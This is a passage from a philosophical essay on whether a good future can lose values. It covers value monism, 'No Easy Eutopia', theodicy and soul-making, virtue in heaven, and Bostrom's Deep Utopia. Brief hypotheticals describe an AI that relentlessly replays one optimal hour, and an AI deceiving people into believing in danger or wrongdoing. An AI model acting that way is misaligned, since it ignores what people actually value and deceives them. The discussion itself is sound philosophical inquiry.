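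### The compatibility conviction

Berlin had already attacked monism in his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. A passage reprinted in *Positive versus Negative Liberty* describes an ancient faith that all the positive values people have believed in must finally be compatible, and may even entail one another. Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Berlin on the Compatibility of Values, Ideals, and "Ends"*, named this the "compatibility conviction" and treated Berlin's wording as one version of it. He also distinguished the lecture's charge that the conviction is demonstrably false from its charge that the conviction does harm by leading people to undervalue freedom of choice, support ruthless tyrants and overlook the variety of human ideals.

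The two charges require different evidence. Berlin argues that someone who believes in a permanent solution to society's problems will think any sacrifice justified to achieve it, and he cites Lenin and Mao. Their record may show that the belief is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. *Reason, Development, and the Conflicts of Human Ends* (1980) calls MacCallum's critique "formalist" and says it obscures the political question of whose values a free person may pursue. That question matters for how anyone should use power, but answering it wouldn't settle whether all values are compatible.

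How well Berlin's argument works depends on which version of the conviction he is attacking. *Value Monism and its Consequences* (Barlow, 2013) distinguishes two. "Brute perfectionism" holds that every value humans can recognise could be realised to the maximum at once. Hardly any philosopher believes this, and Berlin's argument works well against it. "Coherence perfectionism" holds that a supposed value that doesn't fit into a consistent whole either needs reinterpreting or was never a genuine value. For example, if liberty is defined as the capacity to choose one's ends after reflection, and equality as everyone's having that capacity to the same degree, the two no longer conflict.

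Berlin would say that the new definition hides a loss, because some people can no longer do as they like with their money. That may be so, but when a slave owner loses the freedom to own people, it is hard to see what good the world has lost. Anyone who claims that two values conflict therefore has to show that both were worth having, and can't do so by appealing to the ordinary meaning of a word like "liberty". Barlow also denies that belief in harmony leads to tyranny by itself, since someone could be certain that she had found the one correct scheme of values and believe that it included a duty to respect people who reject it.

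### A best world with real losses

Berlin's argument that no world can fully realise every good still allows for a best possible world, which only has to be better than all the alternatives. Suppose three constitutions are possible. One scores 10 for liberty and 2 for equality, another scores 2 and 10, and the third scores 8 for each. If the two values count equally, the third is best, with a total of 16 against 12 for each of the others. Its citizens still have less liberty than they would under the first and less equality than under the second.

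According to Barlow, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that even someone who believes there is only one value can reasonably regret what the best option leaves out. Suppose a woman would get five units of pleasure from hearing one song, and ten from hearing that song and then another. If she chooses both songs, she has nothing to regret, because the better option includes the lesser one. But if she chooses a concert worth ten units over a walk by the sea worth five, she misses out on the walk, and she can regret that without wishing she had chosen differently.

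How much such losses matter depends on their size. Under the best of the three constitutions, people give up two points out of ten on each value, which seems tolerable.

### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single value could mean losing almost everything. His best-known example is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except this one. It finds the best experience it can produce and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

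Suppose the best possible hour scores 10, and 999 other hours, all different, score 9.9 each. An AI that counts only the quality of each hour will replay the best one a thousand times, because that totals 10,000 and living each hour once totals about 9,900. A person who thinks a repeated hour adds nothing would value the replay at 10 and the varied hours at about 9,900, so she would lose 99.9% of the value for a 1% gain in the AI's score.

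Yudkowsky claims only that human values include more than one whose loss would do this much damage, not that every omission would. The result also depends on how hard the AI optimises. The replay scores only 1% higher than the varied hours, so an AI that stopped at a good enough outcome might never choose it. The replay also might not spread everywhere if many agents with different aims shared power and none could impose its favourite hour on the rest. The argument is strongest for one system that has overwhelming power and pursues a fixed function without limit.

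Carlsmith is uncomfortable with where this reasoning leads, because it seems to apply to people too. If a small difference in values can ruin a future that someone optimises hard enough, then Mira and Tomas each have reason to fear a future that the other designs.

The strength of that reason depends on the options. With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for bravery, Mira lost about 13% of the value when Tomas chose Effort over Ease. Now suppose an AI could also build a world that scored 100 for safety and 0 for bravery, or the reverse. Mira would give the first 70 and the second 30, and Tomas, with the opposite weights, would choose the second. She would then lose 57%. But this assumes that safety is just as valuable in a world without bravery. If Mira and Tomas both thought that safety and bravery were worth little without each other, both would choose a mixture, and she would lose less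 from his choice.

### "No Easy Eutopia"

A society could also lose most of the value of the future without any AI that misunderstood its orders. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how large a target a very good future is. Their essay comes before *Convergence and Compromise* in Forethought's series and supports its claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. They define three standards:

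- A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th centile of the ways things could go.
- A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A mostly-great future has at least 50% of that value.

They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Gambles measure the value of the futures in between, as the lottery over Ease and Today did for Mira. A future scores more than 0.5 if having it for certain is better than a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

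Their main test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can join any of a wide range of cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Few people would toss a coin between a common-sense utopia and extinction, which suggests that it is at least mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they think such a utopia could contain serious flaws that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. If more happy lives make the world better, a society confined to one solar system might achieve less than a billionth of the value that one spread across a galaxy could. If only pleasant experience matters, rich lives full of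 friendship and achievement use resources that could have supported blissful "happiness machines". But if knowledge and friendship matter too, filling the future with those machines would be a disaster. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable view. For example, people might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and soon be outnumbered by them.

They add that people have often lived amid moral catastrophes, such as slavery, without recognising them. Many people think one is happening today, but they disagree about whether it is factory farming, abortion or the deaths of poor children. This makes it likely that a future society would also have serious flaws. It doesn't show whether one flaw would remove most of that society's value or only some of it.

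### Multiplying and averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures correspond to five factors, each averaging 1/2, so the average product is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. For this model, the essay takes the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, although its definition uses the 99.99th.

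Averaging the same five factors instead of multiplying them gives a very different picture.

| | Product of five factors | Average of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th centile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th centile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Futures at least half as good as the 99.9th centile | 1.6% | 69% |

If a future's value is the product of its factors, a future better than three quarters of the others has only about 7% of the value of the best feasible one, whereas more than two thirds of futures are mostly-great if value is the average. For example, a future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a product of about 0.07 and an average of 0.74. Each factor has the same distribution in both columns, so the model's pessimistic results come from multiplying the factors.

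Multiplication is plausible for some goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a life that is going well in every way except for severe depression, which may be much closer in value to an average life than to the best ones. But if a world's value is purely the product of goods that include diversity, a world with no diversity is worth the same as extinction, even if everyone in it is happy and free. Addition seems more natural for goods in different places, since a flourishing city makes the world better whatever happens in other cities.

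The estimate also depends on the other assumptions. With two factors instead of five, about 17% of futures would be mostly-great. The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make better decisions about population or the use of space. If the five factors were always equal, the proportion would be about 13%.

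A more serious difficulty is that some futures are worse than extinction, but multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative value. The essay's comparison of moral views gives the worst feasible future a value of −1 or much lower. Allowing negative factors would make things worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. A miserable and oppressive world that scored −0.5 for both happiness and autonomy would get 0.25 from those two factors. Bad things probably need a separate term that subtracts from the total.

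The standard of comparison can also change, because a best feasible future is defined by its place among likely futures. It needn't be close to the best that is physically possible. Suppose there were a thousand star systems, each with its own five randomly drawn factors, and the value of the whole was the average of their products. Good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and the 99.9th centile would fall from 0.48 to about 0.04. Almost every future would then count as mostly-great, although the average future would be no better than before.

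### Whether most moral views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill go beyond the toy model and argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", for different reasons. A fussy view counts very few futures, say fewer than 1%, as mostly-great, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. An "easygoing" view counts many futures as mostly-great.

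Suppose first that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that filled all of them could fall far short, because the best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones. As evidence, the essay cites Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. It also cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. The essay concedes that Russell was probably exaggerating. Remembered intensity is also weak evidence about the value of minds that nobody has built.

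If value has an upper limit that applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution would be too small to bring the total noticeably closer to that limit. Any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the value humanity adds would still be almost proportional to the resources it uses.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, and be low enough for common-sense utopia to get at least halfway to it. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. If it sets a separate limit for each and treats the two symmetrically, one star system's worth of misery gets at least halfway to the limit on bad things. A civilisation filling the reachable universe would then lose half of the achievable value because of misery around one star.

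If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a little misery makes little difference and the view is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a universe no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. They also object that views about the difference humanity makes can rank one gamble above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value.

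These objections have force, but fussy views have strange implications too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The essay acknowledges that this can seem fanatical. Even if only a narrow range of views is easygoing, those views aren't necessarily improbable, because one of them might fit people's considered judgements better than all other views. The classification also covers only views with complete rankings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so someone who can't rank common-sense utopia against a gamble on something better holds neither a fussy nor an easygoing view.

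Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the views' scores, weighted by their credence in each. If they give equal credence to three views that score common-sense utopia 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is about 0.53, which makes it mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that all three views have the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the influence of a view that puts no limit on value to less than a billionth of its previous level, which seems absurd.

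The essay compares other ways of putting moral views on a common scale, which lead to conflicting choices. In its example, a cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Fixing extinction and the best future at the same two values for every view makes the bold option far worse than extinction. Giving every view the same spread of values across possible futures slightly favours the cautious option. Comparing views two at a time, using judgements that each pair shares, strongly favours the bold option. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give more influence to views that set no upper limit on value, but they don't firmly settle on a method.

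## Values that depend on hardship and wrongdoing

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, people bargain instead of fighting, and there is very little suffering. They would therefore have few occasions for values such as courage, compassion and forgiveness, which all require something bad. Whether a utopia has to lose these values depends on how each value is connected to the bad thing it requires, and on whether technology could break that connection.

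### Logical, causal and contrastive dependence

Forgiveness logically requires wrongdoing. If Tomas has never wronged Mira, she has nothing to forgive him for. An AI could convince her that he had stolen from her, but then she would only think she was forgiving him. Courage seems to require only a belief that there is danger, because someone who tackles a robber is brave even if the robber's gun turns out to be a toy. An AI could therefore preserve courage in a safe world by making people believe they were in danger, but those people would still have to be frightened as well as deceived.

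Other goods depend on hardship only as a cause, so they might be produced without it. A man may become patient by nursing his father for years, but a good teacher or some future drug might have made him just as patient. RE:quest's *The Vale of Soul making* (2022), a text for students of religion, lists the existence of such alternatives as a standard objection to justifying suffering by the moral growth it produces. It also notes that suffering makes some people less kind. Suppose a hardship makes everyone who goes through it 10 points worse off. Half of them then grow, which makes them 15 points better off, and the other half become bitter, which makes them another 5 points worse off. The average result is −10 + 7.5 − 2.5 = −5. The people who grew are still 5 points better off overall and can truthfully say the hardship was worth it, so their testimony is a poor guide to its average effect.

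A drug might not replace everything that hardship gives. In *Does heaven lose morally significant freedom and is that a problem*, Rauser (2021) asks why God didn't simply start with heaven, and answers that there is intrinsic value in a history through which a person developed good character. A drug could make Mira patient but couldn't give her the experience of having learned patience. If Rauser is right, the value of that experience would logically depend on hardship, even though patience itself doesn't.

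Contrastive goods, such as relief, get their appeal from comparison with something worse. George Orwell thought people could describe happiness only through such contrasts, as Dickens does when a poor family enjoys a roast goose. Yudkowsky, in *Serious Stories* (2009), quotes Orwell but guesses that human minds could be redesigned to enjoy every goose as much as a starving family would, without anyone having starved. He offers thin evidence, noting that some people are born unable to feel pain and that he has never heard of any of them finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable. Relief would disappear from a painless world, because by definition it follows something unpleasant, but an equal pleasure might replace it.

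Even if happiness did require some contrast, it might not require much. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, a paper on whether a good and all-powerful God could permit evil, Mackie (1955) makes this point about the claim that good can't exist without evil. He suggests that if everything were red, people would have no word for red, but things would still be red. And if something had to be a different color, a tiny speck would be enough.

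### Chautauqua and the World State

The philosopher and psychologist William James, in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), describes a visit to Chautauqua, a lakeside community devoted to education and wholesome recreation. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day and liked it so much that he stayed a week. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved. He wanted something savage to restore the balance, and decided that Chautauqua had lacked danger and struggle.

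On the train home, James saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building and realised that he had been viewing life as a spectator. He had wanted to watch heroism while ignoring the courage of miners, firemen and railway workers. For a time he agreed with Tolstoy that labourers lived the truly admirable lives. But Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer, reported only monotonous toil, without pride or a sense of achievement. James concluded that a significant life needs an ideal as well as the courage and endurance to pursue it.

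James therefore offers only weak support for preserving danger. He thought people would always find ways to combine ideals with courage, and he suspected that even the residents of Chautauqua had hidden struggles. But the social change he was discussing was a fairer distribution of wealth, so his confidence may not extend to a world without any danger.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), John, known as the Savage, grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare. He argues with Mustapha Mond, a ruler of the World State, which has abolished war, old age and strong attachments. Mond calls heroism a symptom of "political inefficiency" because it makes sense only where there are wars, divided loyalties or temptations. Citizens who feel angry or impatient take a drug called soma, which gives them in minutes the self-control that used to take years of moral training. A monthly treatment also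 floods their bodies with adrenaline to reproduce the physical effects of fear and rage. The Savage says he wants real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. When Mond replies that this means claiming the right to be unhappy, and to suffer cancer, hunger and torture, the Savage says he claims all of these.

The monthly treatment illustrates how technology could separate a good from something that usually accompanies it, since it provides the excitement of danger without making anyone brave. The scene is less useful for judging a world without hardship, because the World State also breeds people for their jobs, withholds books and prevents anyone from being alone, and readers may be recoiling from that control. Huxley later wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving the Savage a choice only between an insane utopia and a primitive village. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels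 against Happiness*, adds that Huxley's opposition to utopian planning was equivocal, because he favoured eugenics and accepted control by an elite as a necessary evil.

### Hick's soul-making and Mackie's reply

Philosophers of religion have worked out the case for hardship in more detail because they want to know why a good God would allow it. Hick (1963), in *Philosophy of Religion*, argues that God made the world for "soul-making", in which free people become morally mature, rather than for comfort. He imagines a paradise where nobody can come to harm: a murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank safe refills itself, and a falling climber floats to the ground. The laws of nature would have to stop applying whenever someone was at risk, so there could be no science. Nobody would need to work or help anyone else. Courage would be pointless, and people couldn't form the idea of kindness.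 Hick concludes that this would be the worst of all possible worlds for developing character.

The argument has some force against a world in which harm is impossible, but a utopia could be much safer than the present and still allow some harm. Vaccines prevent disease without suspending any law of nature, and a climber with a good rope can still break her wrist. Hick also exaggerates what kindness requires, since Mira can be kind to Tomas by cooking his favourite dinner when he is neither hungry nor sad. Hick himself says that a world suited to soul-making could contain other trials instead of the ones people face now. *God and the problem of evil*, a short reply to Hick, accepts his premises about souls but objects that they can't justify the type or amount of evil in the world. Someone designing a utopia could agree with Hick about the purpose of hardship and still abolish cancer.

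Mackie calls pain and misery first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness first-order goods. Sympathy with suffering and heroism in danger are second-order goods, because they logically require a first-order evil. To defend God this way, one has to assume that second-order goods outweigh the first-order evils they require. Mackie's main objection is that there are also second-order evils, such as cruelty, callousness and cowardice. Ada's broken leg lets Mira show compassion, but it also lets Tomas be callous. If second-order goods matter most, second-order evils should too, and a good God would eliminate them. One could try to justify them with a third-order good, but then there would be third-order evils to explain, and so on indefinitely.

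Someone deciding whether to keep a hardship has to count Tomas's callousness among its harms if they can predict it, even if he alone is to blame. Defenders of God often reply that humans choose to be cruel and God isn't responsible for their choices, but that reply doesn't help with this decision.

Mackie also rejects the excuse that God uses evil as a means to good, because an all-powerful being wouldn't need the means. Doctors and governments can use this excuse. A surgeon may have to cause pain to save a life, but can't defend the pain this way if anaesthetics are available. Similarly, if the only defence of a hardship is that it produces good character, that defence fails once people have a safer way to produce it.

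### An injury and the compassion it calls forth

Suppose Ada's broken leg counts as −10 and Mira's compassion as +3, for a total of −7. If an AI prevents the injury, there is no injury or compassion, and the total is 0. The world loses a real good but is better by 7 overall. The loss argument's conclusion is true here, but it gives no reason to allow the injury.

A defender of hardship first has to show that removing it would lose something of value. Mackie mentions the view that benevolence is good only as a means to happiness, though he doesn't press it. On this view, the 3 points are just the value of the comfort Mira brings to Ada, and if Ada doesn't need comforting, nothing of value is missing. Similarly, few people would mourn the loss of anaesthetists' skills in a world without pain.

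The defender can reply that compassion is worth having for its own sake. In *And All Shall Be Changed*, a paper on virtue in the Christian afterlife, Bierson explains how something can be valuable for its own sake even though its value depends on circumstances. His example is a father's last letter before his death, which his child treasures for more than its advice. Compassion may likewise be valuable in itself, but only in a world with suffering. This secures the 3 points, but it doesn't make the injury worthwhile, just as the letter's value is no reason to want the father to die.

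The defender could try to justify the injury by claiming that compassion outweighs it. If compassion scored 12, the total would be +2, and preventing the injury would make the world worse. But then a doctor who healed Ada's leg before anyone noticed would have done harm. Mira would also be wishing for a worse world, because anyone who felt compassion for Ada would wish that she had never been hurt.

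The claim is more plausible for small injuries if compassion for a scraped knee is as valuable as compassion for a broken leg. If the scraped knee counts as −1 and the compassion still counts as +3, the total is +2. But if the value of compassion is always three tenths of the injury's harm, no injury is worth keeping, however small.

The defender could also say that an injury followed by compassion forms a valuable pattern, which deserves a bonus on top of the scores for its parts. The bonus would have to exceed 7 for the injury to be worth having. A bonus of 4 would only raise the total to −3. Mackie describes an analogy with music, in which a discord can make a piece more beautiful. But the analogy leaves out Ada's pain, which is an important difference because a discord doesn't hurt anyone.

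All these calculations assume that somebody responds with compassion. If people responded to half of all injuries with callousness, scored at −3, the good and bad responses would cancel out, and preventing an injury would improve the world by 10 on average.

### Virtue without occasions to use it

People might keep a compassionate character even if nobody needed their compassion. Someone who has never been near a fire can still be the kind of person who would run into a burning house to save a child. Suppose 2 of the 3 points come from Mira's compassionate character and 1 from her acting on it. If her character survives in a world without injuries, preventing Ada's injury loses 1 point instead of 3 and improves the world by 9 points overall.

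Philosophers have debated this possibility in connection with heaven, where nobody suffers or does wrong, yet everybody is supposed to be as good as a person can be. According to Bierson, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that the gods of Greek myth can't be courageous because they can't die. Bierson objects that they could still have a courageous disposition, since they might be willing to risk their lives if they were mortal. But he doubts that the gods would have any reason to care whether they had this disposition, just as a modern professor has no reason to care whether he would be good at hunting with a spear.

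People who never risk their lives may still need courage to risk their reputation or position. Bierson grants this but compares them to a retired soldier, for whom courage is still useful, though less so than in the army. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler thought compassion would "happily be lost" in heaven because there would be no misery to pity.

Bierson proposes that virtues are valuable mainly because people need them to enjoy ideal conditions. Without temperance, for example, nobody could enjoy any pleasure for eternity. The point about temperance would also apply to a long-lived society on Earth. His account of courage is harder to apply there, because he thinks people in heaven need courage to enjoy the full bodily presence of God.

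*Virtues of Repair in Paradise* (Byerly 2017) calls a virtue "badly entangled" if people in paradise could have it only if paradise contained something bad or lacked something good. Byerly argues that forgivingness, the disposition to forgive well, isn't badly entangled, because a person can be ready to forgive even if nobody wrongs them. He also argues that people in heaven will go on forgiving, provided that they or people suitably related to them were victims of wrongs. In his account, the best kind of forgiveness includes wanting some good to come to the wrongdoer as a result of the wrong, which a victim can want long afterwards. The first generation in a utopia would also have plenty to forgive, but their great-grandchildren would have much less.

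The claim that virtue survives is hardest to defend for those later generations. Byerly raises the concern that a disposition will fade if nobody uses it. People who go to heaven bring virtues they practised on Earth, but a child born in a utopia would have to develop compassion without ever meeting anyone in distress. Stories and games might provide some practice, though nobody knows whether they would be enough.

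A reader of Rauser's blog asked why God would use suffering to make people courageous if they will never need courage in heaven. In *Will cowards inherit the kingdom of God*, Rauser (2014) replies that the question treats good character as a collection of separate traits. If courage is bound up with the rest of a person's character, she may be better for having acquired it even after the danger has gone. But this again defends having been through hardship, and it gives people who are already good no reason to face more.

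Removing wrongdoing might also limit people's freedom. In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, Pawl and Timpe (2009) discuss how people in heaven can be free if they cannot sin. Rauser suggests that becoming too good to do evil is worth more than keeping the freedom to do it. This view is easier to accept if people become good through their own choices than if someone else makes them incapable of doing wrong.

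### Whether a good world needs good stories

Yudkowsky examines a different argument for keeping some pain. Books on how to write fiction insist that stories need conflict, and his own early stories failed because he let things go well for his characters. The argument runs:

1. A world where nothing goes wrong contains no stories worth reading.
2. People wouldn't want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.
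3. So every good life needs a little pain.

He takes this seriously because it might once have helped him. He used to imagine AI as a genie that granted each person's wishes, and concluded that no interesting story could take place in that world. He now thinks this could have been a clue that he wouldn't want to live there.

But he doesn't accept that the best life makes the best story. Most of the great stories are tragedies, and few readers of *Romeo and Juliet* want to be Romeo. People don't find their lives emptier for lacking the dangers common in fiction, such as assassins. He also suggests that tragedy may dominate literature because a story has to exaggerate to affect its readers, and people can feel extreme pain much more easily than equally extreme pleasure. If so, the lack of good stories about happy people is due to how readers respond, and is weak evidence about whether the characters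 have good lives. James made a similar mistake when he judged Chautauqua by how interesting it was to watch.

A utopia might still lose tragic literature. In *Brave New World*, as Farrell recounts, the slogan writer Helmholtz admires Shakespeare and decides that nobody can write so well without being hurt. Even if Helmholtz is right, a happy society could keep reading Shakespeare. Yudkowsky also suggests that stories may need only striving, not pain, in which case a utopia could have new ones as long as it still offered difficult things to do.

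The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish all suffering and have people act on differences between greater and lesser bliss. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably feasible, but prefers his "path of courage", which would abolish the kinds of pain that destroy people, such as torture and starvation, and make people strong enough to bear the rest, such as broken legs and heartbreak.

His main reason is a worry that removing large parts of human nature could cause the rest to collapse into something much simpler. He admits that he may also prefer the path of courage just because it is the smaller change. A child who grew up without cancer or slavery might see heartbreak as the next evil to abolish. He says he doesn't know whether there is any point in delaying that step.

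A reader of the essay reversed the example by asking whether a child who grew up in a world without pain should try to introduce the kinds of pain that Yudkowsky wants to keep. It is hard to say yes, which suggests that people want to keep heartbreak partly because it is familiar. The two cases differ somewhat, because the child would be imposing pain on people who had arranged their lives without it. But if heartbreak made lives better overall, she would have at least some reason to introduce it.

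### Who bears the hardship

Adding −10 for Ada's broken leg and +3 for Mira's compassion ignores that they belong to different people. Even if the compassion were worth 12, Ada could fairly ask why she should suffer so that Mira can be a better person. The Savage avoids this objection because he claims the right to be unhappy for himself, but he would need a different argument to justify his neighbours having cancer.

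Hick recognises the problem in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), where he says that God's plan can't leave anyone out. Everyone who suffers must eventually share in an endless good and see that it justified what they went through. He thinks that if even one life were finally wasted, God would be either less than perfectly loving or not fully in control. He therefore believes that moral development continues after death, so that people made worse by suffering can still recover. A government or an AI that preserved a childhood disease to give nurses a chance to be kind couldn't promise a child who died of it any such good after death.

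The objection is much weaker when people choose hardships for themselves. A climber chooses to risk falling, and doing so takes courage. Some climbers will get hurt, which gives others occasion for compassion, although nobody arranged the injuries for that purpose. Forgiveness is harder to preserve, because an act that the victim freely agreed to is usually not a wrong. People in a utopia that allowed only chosen hardships would therefore have little to forgive, unless they were still free to do things like break promises and insult one another.

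## Achievement and purpose when nothing needs to be done

In the autumn of 1826, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then twenty, asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about immediately. He realised that he wouldn't, and he sank into a depression that lasted for months. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls later coming to worry that if reformers succeeded in making everyone free and comfortable, nobody would enjoy anything any more, because pleasure might depend on struggle.

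Mill's crisis is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. He had stopped caring about the reforms, and he blamed his education for teaching him to analyse his feelings until they wore away. A depressed person may also expect no joy from anything. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover by giving him a pleasure that everybody could share and that didn't depend on struggle. But he also concluded that people are happiest when busy with something other than their own happiness, such as helping others or practising an art for its own sake. In a perfect world he could still practise an art, but there might be nobody who needed his help.

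The worry that remains is about being useful, and it can be put as an argument:

1. Some kinds of achievement and purpose require a person's effort to make a needed difference, so that something good happens that wouldn't have happened otherwise.
2. In a world where machines do everything better, no human effort makes a needed difference.
3. So those kinds of achievement and purpose can't exist in such a world.

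Sharpe (2023), in *Challenging Utopia*, explains what the philosopher John Danaher calls the "severance problem", the broken link between what people do and what happens in the world. Sharpe distinguishes a task's product value, which comes from its result, from its process value, which comes from doing it, whatever the result. Taking out the rubbish has only product value and building a sandcastle only process value, while cooking has both for people who enjoy it. A cook keeps the process value even if a machine makes better meals, so most hobbies seem to remain worthwhile. But some people enjoy cooking because their family needs dinner, and that enjoyment doesn't fit either category well, since it depends on both the result and the cook having produced it.

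### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the longest recent treatment of the problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that AI goes well and brings about a condition in which human effort has no practical use. He calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, or a "solved world."

In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and look after their homes. Bostrom thinks they could live well if their culture taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, and he gives historical examples of people who lived this way. Under deep redundancy, people lose those other reasons to act too. Tiny robots could keep them fit while they sleep, and an AI could edit their brains to add knowledge that used to take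 years of study.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* says that if a robot nanny were perfectly responsive, and even flawed in all the right ways, parents who looked after their own children would always do them some harm. "Harm" seems too strong, since we don't accuse parents today of harming their child just because the neighbors are more patient. But many parents would hate knowing that their child would do better with the robot, because it would give them a reason to step aside.

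Wealth alone doesn't make people redundant. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people a century later to work very little. They now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gains on consumption, partly on goods that are valuable only if other people have less. If two billionaires both want the longest yacht, no amount of growth can satisfy both. People would still compete for such goods in a solved world, but this wouldn't give anyone a job, because machines would build the yachts.

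Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft body in shape. People get up, earn the rent and brush their teeth because they have to, and he asks what would give their lives shape if they no longer had to.

### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom answers with five kinds of good, each meant to add something the previous ones lack: pleasure, richness of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose and entanglement with other people. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, presents them as successive answers to readers with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

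Pleasure would survive fully and could become far more intense. Bostrom suspects that people dismiss it because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and he says it may be the most important item on the list. Richness of experience, which he calls "experience texture", would survive too. People could take pleasure in understanding truths or contemplating beauty, and with better minds they could understand and appreciate more.

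The obvious objection is boredom. Technology could remove the feeling, but a person who never felt bored might still lead a monotonous life, so Bostrom asks separately whether there would be enough that was really interesting. During his depression, Mill was tormented by a similar fear, that composers would run out of beautiful combinations of notes. According to Alexander, Bostrom isn't sure whether people who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If they did, he suggests, they could adjust their standards and learn to notice finer differences. But a standard that people can change whenever they fail to meet it doesn't rule anything out.

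Bostrom has better replies. He argues that novelty already declines over a normal life, since no lecture is as new to an adult as a toy xylophone is to a one-year-old, and adults find other things to value. People can also enjoy some things repeatedly without tiring of them. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. A long life with a limited number of ingredients could also keep changing, as a kaleidoscope makes new patterns from the same pieces.

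Activity for its own sake, such as dancing, would also survive. Purpose would survive mainly in artificial forms, when people set themselves goals they don't need to reach. Bostrom thinks some natural purposes would remain, most of them arising from what people want from one another, but far fewer than now. A breadwinner's pride in supporting a family would disappear almost entirely, as would a reformer's pride in improving society. He acknowledges that people might have to give up or rethink some values.

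On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. As Hammerton points out, Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would not meet this condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, probably better than people can now, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh a gain in pleasure against a loss of meaning. If the two can't be measured on a common scale, Bostrom's list can show that life in a solved world would be rich, but not that it would be better than a life with less pleasure and more to do.

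Bostrom also hopes that people would discover "quiet values", which are subtler reasons for action, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs now hide these values, as daylight hides the stars. That may be true, but the values may also be quiet because they are small. If honouring a grandmother is worth 1 and feeding a hungry child is worth 100, then once hunger ends, honouring the grandmother becomes the most important thing left to do, but it is still worth only 1.

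The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom considers only people much like himself. Bostrom's book has little for anyone who wants honour, victory over enemies or descendants as numerous as the stars. At least the first two are hard to supply to everybody, since a victory requires somebody to lose. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, gives the milder example of coming first in a contest. Even a society that can turn a mountain into sweets can't give that to everyone who wants it, so contests would leave people something to strive for.

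### Games and difficulty

Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that utopia would consist of games. He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The quickest way for a golfer to get the ball into the hole is to carry it there, but the golfer accepts rules that require a club instead because there would be no golf without them.

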